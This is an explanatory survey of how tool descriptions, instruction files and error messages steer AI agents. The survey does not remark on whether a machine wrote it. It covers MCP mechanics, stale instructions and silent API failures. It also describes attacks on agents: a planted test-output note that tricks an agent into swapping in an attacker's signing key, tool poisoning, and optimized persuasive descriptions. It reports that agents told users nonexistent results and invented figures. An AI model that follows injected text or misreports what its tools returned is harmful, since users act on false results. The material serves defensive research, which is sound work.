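# How documentation and tool descriptions steer AI agents, from stale examples to injected instructions

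## How documentation and tool definitions reach an agent

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop: it calls tools, reads the results and decides the next step. The model produces only text. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how a model without tools can only suggest a list of steps, leaving the user to open the calendar and create the ticket. An agent with tools does these things itself, so it has to know how. It learned some of this in training and reads the rest as it works, in text that other people wrote: descriptions of tools, guides to programming interfaces (APIs), setup instructions, notes that a team keeps for its coding agents, and error messages. Agents often act on such text without testing it, so an outdated or planted line can lead them to take the wrong action.

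### The agent loop

A program called the harness surrounds the model. It assembles the text the model reads, runs the model's tool calls and enforces permissions. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is one example. Anthropic's glossary calls Claude Code the harness and Claude "the model inside it".

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes the general agent loop. The model reads its context, which is the transcript so far, and outputs a proposal consisting of a tool name and concrete arguments. The harness executes the proposal and appends the result to the context as text. The model then reads the longer transcript and makes another proposal. Only the harness touches files and servers, and it does so with the user's privileges.

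Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a short session where a user asks the model to fix the failing tests in `auth.ts`. In the first turn, the model calls a shell tool to run the tests, and three fail. In the second, it reads the source file and the test file. In the third, it edits the source and runs the tests again, and they pass. Its fourth output is a sentence reporting the fix, with no tool call, so the loop ends.

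A larger job can chain dozens of calls, and instructions, tool definitions, file contents and old results accumulate in the context from one call to the next. When the context approaches the model's limit, Claude Code replaces the older history with a summary, which may omit a specific instruction from early in the conversation.

### A tool definition and one call through it

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 and by which servers offer tools to agents. In its July 2026 release post, Model Context Protocol (2026) put downloads of its main developer kits at close to half a billion a month. The specification page, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), includes a small weather tool. Without its optional title and icon, the definition looks like this:

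```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Get current weather information for a location",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "required": ["location"],
    "properties": {
      "location": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "City name or zip code"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The name identifies the tool. The description is free text for the model about what the tool does and when to use it. The machine-readable schema lists the parameters and their types, and here it makes `location` required. Schemas can also contain free text, such as the note about city names and zip codes.

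Suppose a user in New York asks whether to take an umbrella. The harness sends the model the question together with the definition. The model doesn't have to call the tool. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* points out that an agent asked this question might answer from general knowledge or ask where the user is. If the model does pick the tool, it outputs the name `get_weather` and the argument "New York", and the harness forwards both to the server in a `tools/call` request. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse the call. The server replies with a line of text giving 72°F and partly cloudy skies, plus a flag indicating that no error occurred. The harness appends the reply to the context, and the model reads it and tells the user that an umbrella isn't needed.

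Software can check part of this exchange. A server that validates its inputs will reject a call with no location, or with a number where the schema requires a string. This validation does not cover the free text. In the specification's second weather tool, which also defines the format of its output, the schema types the temperature as a number and a plain-English note gives the unit as Celsius. If the developer switched the readings to Fahrenheit without updating the note, every response would still pass validation, and the agent would read 72 degrees Fahrenheit as 72 degrees Celsius.

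### How tool lists arrive and change

Until mid-2026, an MCP client, the part of the harness that talks to servers, opened each connection with a handshake. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that the protocol removed both the handshake and the session that followed it. A client now sends a `tools/list` request when it wants the definitions, so it is only roughly right to say that they arrive "at connection". The server returns the current set, which may vary with the caller's permissions but not by connection.

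A client doesn't have to request a server's tool list every time it needs it. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), each list comes with a lifetime in milliseconds, during which the client may treat its copy as fresh. The specification's example uses 300,000, or five minutes. Once the lifetime expires, the copy is stale, and the client should fetch a new one when it next needs the list. The lifetime is only a hint, and a server may change its tools before it expires.

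Notifications let clients learn of changes to the tool list sooner. Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) describes a stream that a client opens to request these notifications. A server must not send them to a client that has not requested them. A notification indicates only that the list changed, so the client has to fetch the list again to find out how.

Old definitions can remain in use at several points along this route. When a refresh fails, for example, Claude Code keeps the tools it last fetched until a later refresh succeeds, according to Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to tools via MCP*. Earlier versions replaced them with an empty list after a temporary network error, which was arguably worse. With servers on the new revision, if the notification stream keeps dropping, Claude Code may wait about six hours before reopening it. An optional cache, off by default for most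 users, can load a tool list saved in an earlier session.

Some clients may ignore the notice. In *MCP*, a thread on the code editor Cursor's forum about notices ignored mid-session, one contributor describes a server that offers only a login tool at first and adds the user's own tools after login. If the client ignores the notice, the user has to restart the session to get those tools.

These mechanisms keep the client's copy of a tool description in sync with the server's, but they don't check whether the description matches the tool's behavior. If a developer changes how a tool behaves and forgets to update its description, the server will keep sending the old one, and clients will treat it as current because it matches the server's copy.

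### What else the agent reads, and when

Tool definitions share the context with several other kinds of text. The table gives the usual arrangement in Claude Code.

| Text | When it enters the context | Role in which it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt from the harness's maker | With every request | System prompt |
| Tool definitions | Built-in tools: with every request. MCP tools: names first, schemas when the model searches for them | Definitions of callable tools, next to the system prompt |
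| Project instruction file | At session start; files in subfolders when the agent reads something there | User message |
| Skill (a packaged set of instructions for one kind of task) | Short description at session start; full text on use | Instructions added to the conversation |
| README, API guide, source code | When the agent opens the file | Tool output |
| Response or error message | After a call | Tool output |

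Teams use instruction files to record build commands, coding conventions and the layout of a project. Claude Code looks for a file named CLAUDE.md, and Anthropic notes that it can now load AGENTS.md, the name other coding agents use, instead. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that the file's content reaches the model as a user message after the system prompt. It also warns that this content is context, which Claude is not guaranteed to follow strictly.

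*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reproduces the preamble that Claude Code puts before the instruction file. It tells the model that the instructions override default behaviour and "you MUST follow them exactly as written". Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, adds no such emphasis. It places AGENTS.md in a user message, under a heading with the project's path, and wraps the content in an INSTRUCTIONS tag. Both harnesses put the user's personal file and the project's file into one message, with the personal file first.

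Claude Code reads the main file from disk once, at the start of a session. According to Anthropic's support page, an edit made mid-session takes effect only when the user compacts the conversation, opens the file through the memory command or starts a new session. If a colleague corrects a wrong line while the agent is working, the agent still has the old line until then. Claude Code also strips block-level HTML comments before the model sees the file. If a maintainer uses such a comment as a reminder to revise a rule after a migration, the model will see the rule but not the reminder.

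A document's role in an agent's context depends on how it is loaded, whatever its type. A README normally enters as tool output when the agent opens it. But a CLAUDE.md file can import other files by path, and Claude Code expands these imports at launch. If a team imports its README this way, the README's text is loaded at session start as part of the project's instructions.

Error messages reach the agent the same way as any other result. MCP distinguishes errors in the request, such as a call to an unknown tool, from errors in execution, such as a departure date in the past. The specification recommends that clients pass execution errors to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. An error message therefore also serves as advice from the server's author on what to do next.

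### Description and command in one context

An agent reads documentation at the moment of acting. The guide's text sits in the model's context alongside the user's request, and the model works out its next call from all of it. In conventional software, a developer reads the guide and writes the call, and the program keeps making that call the same way even if the guide later changes.

The harness labels each part of the model's input by role, and training teaches models to give some roles more authority than others. A label records where a text came from, but not whether a given sentence in it is a description or an instruction, and the sentence's grammar is a poor guide. Xu and Wu give the example of a project file with the line "Use print() for progress messages", which is phrased as a command but records how the code looked when someone wrote the line.

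A tool description can also include a plain fact solely to change what the agent does. The MCP specification, for example, advises the maker of a shopping-cart tool to state in its description how long an unused basket lasts, such as 24 hours, so that the model has this information when deciding whether to create one.

If a team wants a rule to hold regardless of what the model has read, it has to enforce the rule outside the context. In Claude Code, it can do this with a hook, which is the team's own code that the harness runs before a tool call and that can block the call. If it does, the model receives the refusal as more text in its context.

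### Stale instructions and prompt injection

A stale instruction is one that was correct when written but that a later change made wrong. The shopping-cart description becomes stale when the server's operator cuts the lifetime of a basket to one hour. Xu and Wu found a real case at the database company Supabase. The company moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React framework, but for 13 days agents could still read in one of its skill files that the dashboard used version 18 and that they should avoid the newer patterns. The maintainers then corrected the file.

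Prompt injection is text that someone places in material an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. Bouras and colleagues describe a test file that an attacker has added to a repository. When the agent runs the tests, the output includes an official-looking note that a signing key has changed and that the key in a certain source file must be replaced to restore the build. The new key belongs to the attacker, who can use it to forge login tokens. Attackers can also plant such text in READMEs, instruction files, skills, code comments and tool definitions. Planting it in a tool definition is called tool poisoning.

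Stale examples and injected instructions both steer an agent because it acts on text it has not checked. A sentence like "the signing key has changed, replace it here" could be an injected instruction or an honest note left over from last year's rotation. Nobody wants the outcome of a stale line, and its author would usually be glad to correct it, but the author of an injected line chose the wording for its effect and can try another if the first one fails.

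Which checks help depends on this difference. Checking a text's origin can expose an injection, but not reliably. Bouras and colleagues class AGENTS.md as untrusted because any contributor to a repository can change it, while Claude Code and Codex CLI both pass project instruction files to the model as instructions. Checking the origin of a stale line doesn't help, because the right person wrote it and meant it. Comparing the line with the current software would catch the React mistake, but it would help less with the false note about the key, since nothing in the source code shows whether a key has been rotated.

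## How names, descriptions and examples decide which tool is chosen

Suppose an agent has two weather tools from two companies, and a user asks whether it will rain in New York. The model receives the request along with both tools' definitions and outputs the name of one tool. It doesn't have access to either tool's code, so unless it has already called one of them in the same session, its only information about how they behave is what their makers wrote.

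Peiran Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, put this into a formula. They describe each tool by its name, its description, its schema and its implementation, meaning the code that runs when an agent calls it. For a request q, the model picks the tool with the highest probability:

```
chosen tool = argmax over i of P(tool_i | q, name_i, description_i, schema_i)
```

The model never sees a tool's implementation, so it has to choose from the text that describes the tool. If two tools run identical code, the model is more likely to choose the one whose text better fits the request. It may call nothing if the right tool's description is too vague, or call the wrong tool if that tool's description is so broad that it seems a better match.

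A tool also has to be in the model's context before the model can choose it. Claude Code at first loads only the names of MCP tools, so the initial selection there depends largely on names.

### What edited wording does

In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much the wording of a tool's description alone can change which tool a model chooses. They took test cases from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark, where each request comes with one suitable tool. To each case they added a second tool with the same interface but an edited description. They ran every case with the tools in both orders to separate the effect of wording from that of list position. A tool earned credit if the model called it with correct arguments and never with incorrect ones.

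The researchers tested eight kinds of edit to tool descriptions. Some were meant to persuade, using an assertive claim that the tool is the best for its purpose, a statement that its developers actively maintain it, the name of a well-known company, or an impressive number. Others added a usage example, changed the length or tone, or brought in other languages. Assertive wording had the largest effect of any single edit, and GPT-4.1 chose tools that had it up to seven times as often. When several edits were combined, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, used the edited tools over ten times as often as the originals.

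Faghih and colleagues then compared the strongest edits directly on 17 models of various sizes. Assertive wording and the stacked edit worked best. Claims of active maintenance were especially effective on proprietary models, while company names and numbers had smaller effects. Larger models, and models trained to reason before answering, were about as easy to sway as the others.

Both tools in this design have the same interface and fit the request, so the model has little else to go on. The tenfold figure applies to such near-ties. It gives no reason to think that a model would choose a weather tool with a boastful description over a currency converter when the user wants an exchange rate. But marketplaces do offer several tools for the same job, and models choose among them unevenly even without deliberate edits. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models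 on sets of functionally equivalent tools. The models either kept choosing one provider or favored tools that appeared earlier in the context.

### Automatic optimization

*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses trial and error to find wording that makes agents more likely to choose a provider's tool. The attacker is an ordinary seller in a tool marketplace who can change the tool's name and description but not its schema. A language model proposes a new name and description, and the attacker measures how often an agent picks the tool across a set of user requests. The model is then given that rate, the earlier attempts and the competitors' listings, and proposes another version. The process runs for ten rounds by default, and the attacker keeps the best version.

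Sneh and colleagues tested the attack on ten tasks, such as weather forecasting and email validation, with five real APIs for each, so an even split would give every tool 20% of the requests. For comparison, they also added one fixed suffix, adapted from Faghih and colleagues' edits, to the target tool's description. In it, they claimed that the tool was "the most effective function for this purpose", was actively maintained, was trusted by OpenAI and had over 100,000 users. The table gives the percentage of requests on which each model picked the target tool. "Paraphrased" means the agent's own model first rewrote every description in neutral language.

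| Model | No attack | ToolTweak | ToolTweak, paraphrased | Fixed suffix | Fixed suffix, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20 | 82 | 49 | 69 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 19 | 49 | 30 | 56 | 21 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 19 | 74 | 63 | 76 | 38 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 20 | 51 | 33 | 89 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 34 | 27 | 38 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20 | 46 | 34 | 61 | 33 |

The fixed suffix beat the optimized text on five of the six models. But the optimized text held up better under paraphrasing, probably because its bias comes from factual-sounding claims and implicit comparisons that survive a change of tone. When Sneh and colleagues adapted the attack to the paraphrasing, DeepSeek's rate rose back from 49% to 60%.

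Their other defense was a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. The attack descriptions had slightly lower perplexity than the human-written ones, and the two sets of scores overlapped almost completely, so no cut-off could separate them. The attack texts were usually much longer, and combining length with perplexity separated most of them from the human-written ones. An attacker who knew about a filter that used length could presumably write shorter text.

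A tool's name also affects how often it is chosen. In a side test, two tools that were identical except for a final "1" or "2" in their names received very different shares of the calls. In rare cases Gemini, acting as the attacker, copied a competitor's tool name instead of improving its own, and the API rejected the duplicate.

### Tests on 2026 models

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 or 2025, and several are small. *Advertising to Agents* (Haochuan Wang, 2026) reports a closely related test on two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. Wang fixed the hypotheses and analysis in advance. Each trial offered two tools and required the model to call one. Wang distinguished praise, such as "a world-class weather forecast tool", from specifications that a buyer could check, such as a 9 km forecast grid.

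Four kinds of praise together raised a tool's share of picks by about 43 percentage points on both models. On nano, a checkable specification added 28 points, about as much as the 31 from a single superlative. Wang treats these results as provisional until independent raters finish confirming that none of the praise contains a factual claim. An earlier, exploratory round with five models showed the same pattern. The sales-heavy listing won 68% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 95% on DeepSeek-V3, where an even split would be 50%.

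Neither small model ever picked a tool that covered the wrong region or language, even when its description praised it. But when a tool's numeric limit was too small for the job, praise raised nano's picks of that tool from 16% to 51%, and mini's from 0% to 21%. The worst case was a request involving a 300 MB file, with one tool limited to 5 MB and the other to 2 GB. Nano picked the 5 MB tool half the time without praise and 80% of the time with it.

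List order affected the choice as much as any wording did. When two listings were identical, both small models favored the first by about 72 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually chose the second.

Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026), in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, used larger models and a more hostile setting. A legitimate server offered a tool that fetches a dataset and stores it. An attacker's server offered a rival, and the experimenters varied the rival's name, description and schema. MCP requires unique names only within a server, so the rival could use exactly the same name. Each model faced ten phrasings of the request, five times each. These rows show the percentage of trials in which the model called the attacker's tool:

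| Rival's name | Rival's description | Rival's schema | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7 Max | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Unrelated | Unrelated | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same | Copied | Unrelated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same | Copied | Compatible | 100 | 100 | 100 | 84 | 6 |
| Unrelated | Copied | Compatible | 0 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated | Copied, plus claims of authority | Compatible | 4 | 20 | 50 | 42 | 0 |

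Copying a tool's name and description had no effect while the attacker's schema required irrelevant arguments. Once the schema fitted, three models called the attacker's tool every time. The two definitions were then almost identical, so a model had no reason in the text to prefer either. Random guessing would have picked the real tool about half the time, so a rate of 100% suggests a fixed tie-breaker, perhaps list position. Claude Sonnet 5 instead asked for clarification in 94% of trials. That is much safer, though the user must then work out which of two nearly identical tools is the real one.

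The last two rows isolate the effect of persuasion because they differ only in phrases such as "enterprise-approved" or "officially verified". Those phrases changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's result by 42 points. GPT-5.4's result barely changed in this run, but its average rose to 25% when Anbiaee and colleagues repeated the test with five different unrelated names.

Wording therefore also affected newer and larger models, although the effect varied a lot between them. Neither study covers the most capable models available in December 2026.

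### What real descriptions contain

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DOCSCHISEL*, examined the documentation of 24,955 tools in 14 research datasets and sorted its contents into 17 kinds of information. All 14 datasets give a tool's name and what it does, and 13 give the names and types of the inputs. Only four include usage examples, two include advice on usage, and two include constraints on when an agent may call the tool. A single dataset supplies about two thirds of the tools, so these counts reflect how dataset builders document tools more than they reflect the average tool on the market.

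Lu and colleagues also tested the fields' effects by removing one at a time from 26 office tools, or adding it where it was missing, and running agents built on GPT-4o, GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. A single change shifted the task success rate by 6.34 percentage points on average. For 12 of the 17 fields, the direction of the effect differed between models. For example, deleting the labels that mark parameters as optional lowered the success rate for GPT-4o and GLM-5 but raised it by 7.5 points for Claude Haiku 4.5.

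The effect of a change also depended on the kind of task. With GPT-4o, labeling required parameters helped slightly in data analysis and calendar work but lowered performance by 5.61 points in email management. Adding constraints on when to call a tool was one of the few changes that helped GPT-4o in all three areas, by between 0.75 and 11.25 points. These constraints are also one of the two rarest fields in tool descriptions.

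Audits of live MCP servers found much the same gaps. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) turned published advice on writing descriptions into a scoring rubric that covers, among other things, a clear purpose, guidance on when to use the tool, stated limitations, explained parameters and examples. A language model then scored the descriptions of 856 tools from 103 servers. It found at least one defect in 97.1% of them, and 56% failed to state the tool's purpose clearly. Both official servers from large companies and community servers had these problems. Many of the defects are omissions, so a description with a defect isn't necessarily false.

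One example is a stock-price tool for Yahoo Finance. Its description included an instruction to use either a period or "start and end", but not the names or format of the two date parameters. An agent asked about one past month could fall back on the period setting and download several years of prices. A second version of the tool included the parameter names and date format, and the agent using it requested only the dates it needed.

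Peiran Wang and colleagues audited a larger set of 10,831 servers, checking for inaccuracy as well as omission. They found wrong parameter meanings on 3,449 servers, almost a third, missing descriptions of return values on 3,093, and repeated tool names on 73%. They attribute these problems to developers who write the code first and the description last.

Tool descriptions rarely include information about risk. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) covers 1,856 MCP tools. About 65% had just a basic description, and only 7% included anything relevant to security.

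### Whether better descriptions solve the problem

Better tool descriptions help agents. Hasan and colleagues had a language model fill in every missing component of the descriptions, then ran agents on a benchmark of MCP tasks. Task success rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points, but the agents took 67% more steps, and performance fell in about one case in six. Shorter descriptions often worked as well as the full ones. Although guides often recommend usage examples, removing them caused no statistically detectable loss for any model in any area of the benchmark.

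Stating a tool's risks in its description can also change which tool an agent chooses. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports results for descriptions that stated each tool's privilege class and cost. On a strict measure of over-privileged choices, Qwen3.5-397B's rate fell by 19.3 percentage points from 38.4%, and GPT-5.2's fell by 3.3 points from 5.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 started at 1.5% and showed no measurable change. DeepSeek-v3.2 improved on the strict measure, but the share of scenarios in which it used any risky tool rose from 62.9% to 71.3%.

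General advice on writing descriptions is of limited use because different models need different text. The four standards that Peiran Wang and colleagues propose also conflict, since a description should be concise yet complete enough to cover errors and side effects. Lu and colleagues tune the documentation to the agent that will read it. Their system analyzes the agent's failed runs, revises the fields for each tool and tests the result. On 74 tools, it nearly doubled the task success rate relative to the original documentation. The system needs test requests with known correct outcomes, and the tuned text may stop helping when the team switches to another model, even if the tool hasn't changed.

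Accurate wording and persuasive wording influence tool selection in the same way. Peiran Wang and colleagues compared functionally equivalent servers, each of which had a 20% chance of being selected at random. The server whose description met their standards won 72% of the selections. With persuasive wording, ToolTweak raised a tool's share from the same 20% to between 34% and 82%. The experiments differ in models and tasks, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the effects are similar in size. A provider that wants more traffic can get it by documenting its tool properly or by boasting, which takes less effort.

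Haochuan Wang's results suggest that honest providers will end up boasting too. Stacking praise in a tool's description raised its chance of selection on nano from 53% to 96%. Each provider gains by adding praise, whatever the others do. If they all add it, their shares return to where they started, and the descriptions are longer and less informative.

A system prompt warning that some tools were commercial partners made only one of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose the promoted tool less often, by 12 points. A "Sponsored" label reduced selection by 26 to 34 points on four models but barely affected DeepSeek-V3. Labeling also requires someone to know which listings should be labeled.

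Hiding the sales text from the agent was more effective. For tools with numeric limits, nano picked the capable tool in 49% of trials when the rival tool was praised and the limits appeared in prose. That rose to 88% when the limits were in structured fields and there was no praise. Most of the gain came from removing the praise, since nano already scored 84% when the limits were in prose and neither tool was praised. Haochuan Wang therefore recommends that registries, the directories where agents find tools, control the structured fields themselves, hide the sales text from agents and shuffle the order of the listings.

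Paraphrasing and structured fields both remove tone, but neither verifies claims. If an email service cuts its limit from 500 recipients to 100 and nobody updates the field, an agent with 120 recipients will still pick that service. Registries would have to verify the fields, which Wang did not test. Faghih and colleagues propose using records of how a tool performed for agents in the past instead. These records would show the email service failing on large mailings, as long as it returns an error when it fails.

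## How parameter descriptions shape a call and hide its failure

Once a model has picked a tool, it also relies on text to fill in the arguments. The sample weather tool in Anthropic's *Define tools* has two string parameters, `location` and `unit`. The description of `location` reads "The city and state, e.g. San Francisco, CA". The schema for `unit` includes an enumeration, or enum, which lists the only permitted values, `celsius` and `fahrenheit`. If a user asks for the weather in Boston in metric units, the model has to turn "Boston" into "Boston, MA" by imitating the example, and "metric" into `celsius` by choosing from the list. Software can check the unit against the list, but it can't check the city in the same way, because "Boston", "boston mass" and "Bostn" are all valid strings.

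Schemas can also require a format, such as a date, or set bounds on a number. A validator can reject a call that breaks these constraints after the model has written it. In strict mode, which Anthropic offers and OpenAI's *Function calling* recommends always enabling, the API restricts the model's output as it is writing, so the arguments have to fit the schema. Without strict mode, Anthropic's *Strict tool use* warns, Claude might enter "two" as the number of passengers on a booking. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists minimums and maximums among the constraints that strict mode doesn't support, but Anthropic's sample flight tool gets around this by listing the numbers 1 to 10 as an enum. Even in strict mode, Claude may return an enum value with different capitalization, which would matter to a server that accepts `vp` but not `VP`.

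Many parameter constraints appear only in a sentence or an example, and a call that breaks one still reaches the server.

### Four calls to one search service

In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied what servers do with such calls. They first sent four requests to a commercial service for finding people by job and employer. The requests differed only in how the seniority and company size filters were written.

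| Seniority | Company size | People found |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | none | 160,884 |

The service writes a range with a comma, so `51,200` means 51 to 200 employees. All four responses had status code 200, which signals success, and none contained an error. In the second call, a reasonable synonym removed every vice president from the results. In the third, a hyphen in place of the comma made the server ignore the company size, as the identical count in the fourth row shows.

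An agent that made only the third call could not tell that the result was wrong. It would have 160,884 records in the right format, most of them for people at companies of the wrong size. Li and colleagues consider this more dangerous than the empty result, which might make a careful reader suspicious.

### The three-call test

A single response doesn't show whether the server applied a filter, so the test compares three calls. The base call leaves the filter out. The valid call adds it with a value the server accepts, and the altered call adds it with a changed value. Li and colleagues compare how many results each call returns and which five come first.

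| Result of the altered call | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The server or a validator rejects it | Honest error |
| Same as the valid call | Normalized: the server interpreted the variant correctly |
| Nothing, although the valid call found something | Silent empty |
| Same as the base call | Silent drop |
| Anything else | Silent coercion: the server gave the value some other meaning |

In the example, `vice_president` causes a silent empty and `51-200` causes a silent drop. If the server had instead read `51-200` as "51 or more" and returned 90,000 people, that would have been a silent coercion.

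The alterations imitate what a language model might write. They include synonyms, plurals, capital letters, stray spaces, different separators, out-of-range numbers and slightly wrong parameter names. A script derives them from the schema and a short list of synonyms.

Real services can return different results for the same call. One query found 3,216,043 records and, two calls later, 3,216,042, so the researchers ran each base call twice and allowed for small differences. They dropped endpoints whose base call gave inconsistent results. Of the 135 parameters they probed, they excluded 22 because the server rejected the supposedly valid value and 42 because even a valid value left the result unchanged. Some of those 42 may be filters that the server always ignores, so excluding them can only make silent failure look rarer than it is. That left 219 altered calls on 71 parameters from 27 vendors.

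### Which constraints lead to an error

The altered call produced an error in all 111 cases where the schema contained a constraint that software could check, but 44 of 61 calls failed silently when the constraint existed only in prose. Both figures exclude calls that the server interpreted correctly.

The 111 errors are little evidence of how the vendors' own APIs behave. The calls went through Monid, a service that gives access to many vendors' APIs through one account, and Monid's own validator raised 110 of the errors before the requests reached a vendor. A validator with a list of permitted values rejects anything else, so the perfect score was almost guaranteed. An agent that calls a vendor directly might well get a silent failure on a parameter with an enum.

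The 44 silent failures are more informative because those requests passed validation and the vendors then mishandled them. Monid's checks were also inconsistent. When Li and colleagues sent an undeclared parameter to five endpoints, one rejected it and four ignored it.

They also examined 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public API documents. Only 15.2% had any constraint that software could check, and 7.5% had an enum. Almost 30% had no description.

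The 85% includes parameters that aren't defective, such as a search phrase or a person's name, which need no list of permitted values. The audit's deliberately conservative pattern matcher found a list of permitted values stated only in prose for 0.3% of parameters, a format for 1.6% and a bound for 0.5%. But because an API has many parameters, 40.1% of the documents had at least one such constraint missing from the schema.

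Of the 1,966 parameters available through Monid, 2.4% listed their allowed values only in prose, eight times the rate in the public API documents. Li and colleagues suggest that programs generate many public documents from source code and copy the enums across, while people who write descriptions for agents tend to put the options in a sentence. If so, the problem is worse in tools made for agents than in the public documents.

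### Vocabularies that models can and can't guess

Li and colleagues then tested whether models would make these mistakes unprompted. They gave 12 models from eight families requests in ordinary English, such as finding people who work in human resources at US companies. The first round covered three parameters from one vendor. None had an enum, but their descriptions revealed different amounts of the vocabulary.

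The description of the department filter was "Person department(s), e.g. 'executive'." The researchers found by trial and error that the vendor accepted 18 terms, including `hr`, `it` and `support`. The terms `human_resources`, `security` and `customer_service` returned nothing. Models missed the accepted vocabulary in all 88 attempts.

The other two descriptions listed all the options, and only 9 of 178 attempts failed. When asked to find people with a "verified" email address, models sent the accepted term, `valid`, all 23 times. So the models could translate ordinary words into a vendor's terms when they had the list, even if it was only in prose.

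When Li and colleagues moved the department vocabulary into an enum, silent failures fell to 0 of 89. The improvement appeared in every model that made enough calls to compare. A complete list in prose also shows the model the options, but an enum lets a validator catch the occasional value that isn't among them, which happened in 3 of 395 calls.

However, the 88 failures all come from one parameter, and having zero silent failures doesn't mean every call was right. One task asked for engineers, but the recovered list has no term for engineering. A model with that list has to pick a related term such as `it` or `product`, which returns people but perhaps not engineers.

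A car marketplace's documentation described a vehicle's condition as "used or new", but the server also accepted `cpo`, for certified pre-owned. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models sent `used` in all 23 attempts and got a list of plausible cars that didn't meet the request. Li and colleagues call this a semantic downgrade, in which the model weakens the request to fit the documented options. Their three-call test can't detect it because the call is valid and the server executes it correctly.

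A downgrade like this can happen even if the list was complete when someone wrote it, because the vendor may add an option later. Strict mode would make it worse, because if the outdated list is in an enum, the model can't send the new value even if the user names it.

Leaving a parameter's accepted values undocumented did no harm when those values were common knowledge. The description of a third vendor's language filter listed no values, and the filter returned nothing for full language names, but every model sent standard codes such as `en` and `fr`. Anthropic's "e.g. San Francisco, CA" is probably safe too, because the American format for place names is also common knowledge.

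The number of visible parameters also mattered. When the models saw all 20 of an endpoint's parameters, two of them always filled in a field whose value they couldn't know, such as the marker for the next page of results, while five others never did. One model put an asterisk in every field, a wildcard it had invented. Li and colleagues showed only the three relevant parameters in the main experiment, but an agent in ordinary use would often see all 20.

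### What agents told their users

In the next experiment, the models received the server's response and could call again before answering, for up to four turns. Of 192 runs, 94 ended with an empty result caused by a vocabulary mismatch.

Models tried again in 11 of the 94 cases (12%) and never recovered. When looking for information security staff, they tried `information_security`, then `security`, then `cybersecurity`, and each returned nothing. The accepted term was `it`, which they were unlikely to find by trying synonyms of "security". Another model, looking for engineers, removed the department filter itself and received 42,619,384 people, which had the same effect as a silent drop.

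Li and colleagues treat the 12% as the share of failures that agents detected. The true share is probably higher, because the 12% counts only retries. One Claude model didn't retry but correctly told the user that the department value might need to be different.

In 41% of the 94 runs, the agent told the user that no such people existed. Some of these answers came with a caveat, but 28% had none, including the statement that "there are no people working in engineering roles at US companies". In another 12%, the agent supplied a number that the tool hadn't returned, such as five to seven million engineers. The models didn't claim that there were no such people when a query matched real records, so the false answers came from the failed calls and not from a general tendency to deny that records exist.

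The evidence for these behaviors is fairly narrow despite the number of models tested. The agent experiments covered three vendors, compared with 27 in the tests of altered calls, and all of those tests used read-only services that cost at most two cents a call. All four researchers are affiliated with Monid, which benefits from the conclusion that agents need published schemas and a validator. They disclose this and have released an identifier for every call so that others can check the results. The measurements of live services depend on Monid, unlike the audit of public documents.

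### Silent failures in public research services

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, found the same behavior without Monid. They sent requests containing plausible mistakes to 15 public research APIs covering subjects such as genes, proteins and scientific papers. Eleven failed silently on at least one mistake. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned exactly the unfiltered count, which in the worst case was 691 times too large. Three dropped a filter when its value contained a typo. Six of the 14 they could test for page limits returned fewer records than requested, without an error.

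They also measured how one wrong word in the documentation affects models' answers. Seven open-weight models answered counting questions with nine of these APIs. With correct documentation, the models got 92.1% of the answers right. When the researchers changed the name of one filter in the documentation, 89.8% were wrong. Three newer models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family did better, but still gave wrong answers 57.8% of the time.

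The researchers introduced this error on purpose, but a vendor would introduce the same one by renaming a filter without updating the guide. The API still works, and the agent follows its instructions correctly.

### Missing documentation compared with wrong documentation

Removing documentation does less harm than this. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 212 tasks with working tools from ToolBench, a public benchmark. GPT-4 first completed the tools' documentation. The models then attempted the tasks with four versions of it: the full text, one without parameter descriptions, one without descriptions of what the tool does, and one with neither. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. Model sizes are in billions of weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

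| Model | Full | No parameter descriptions | No tool descriptions | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
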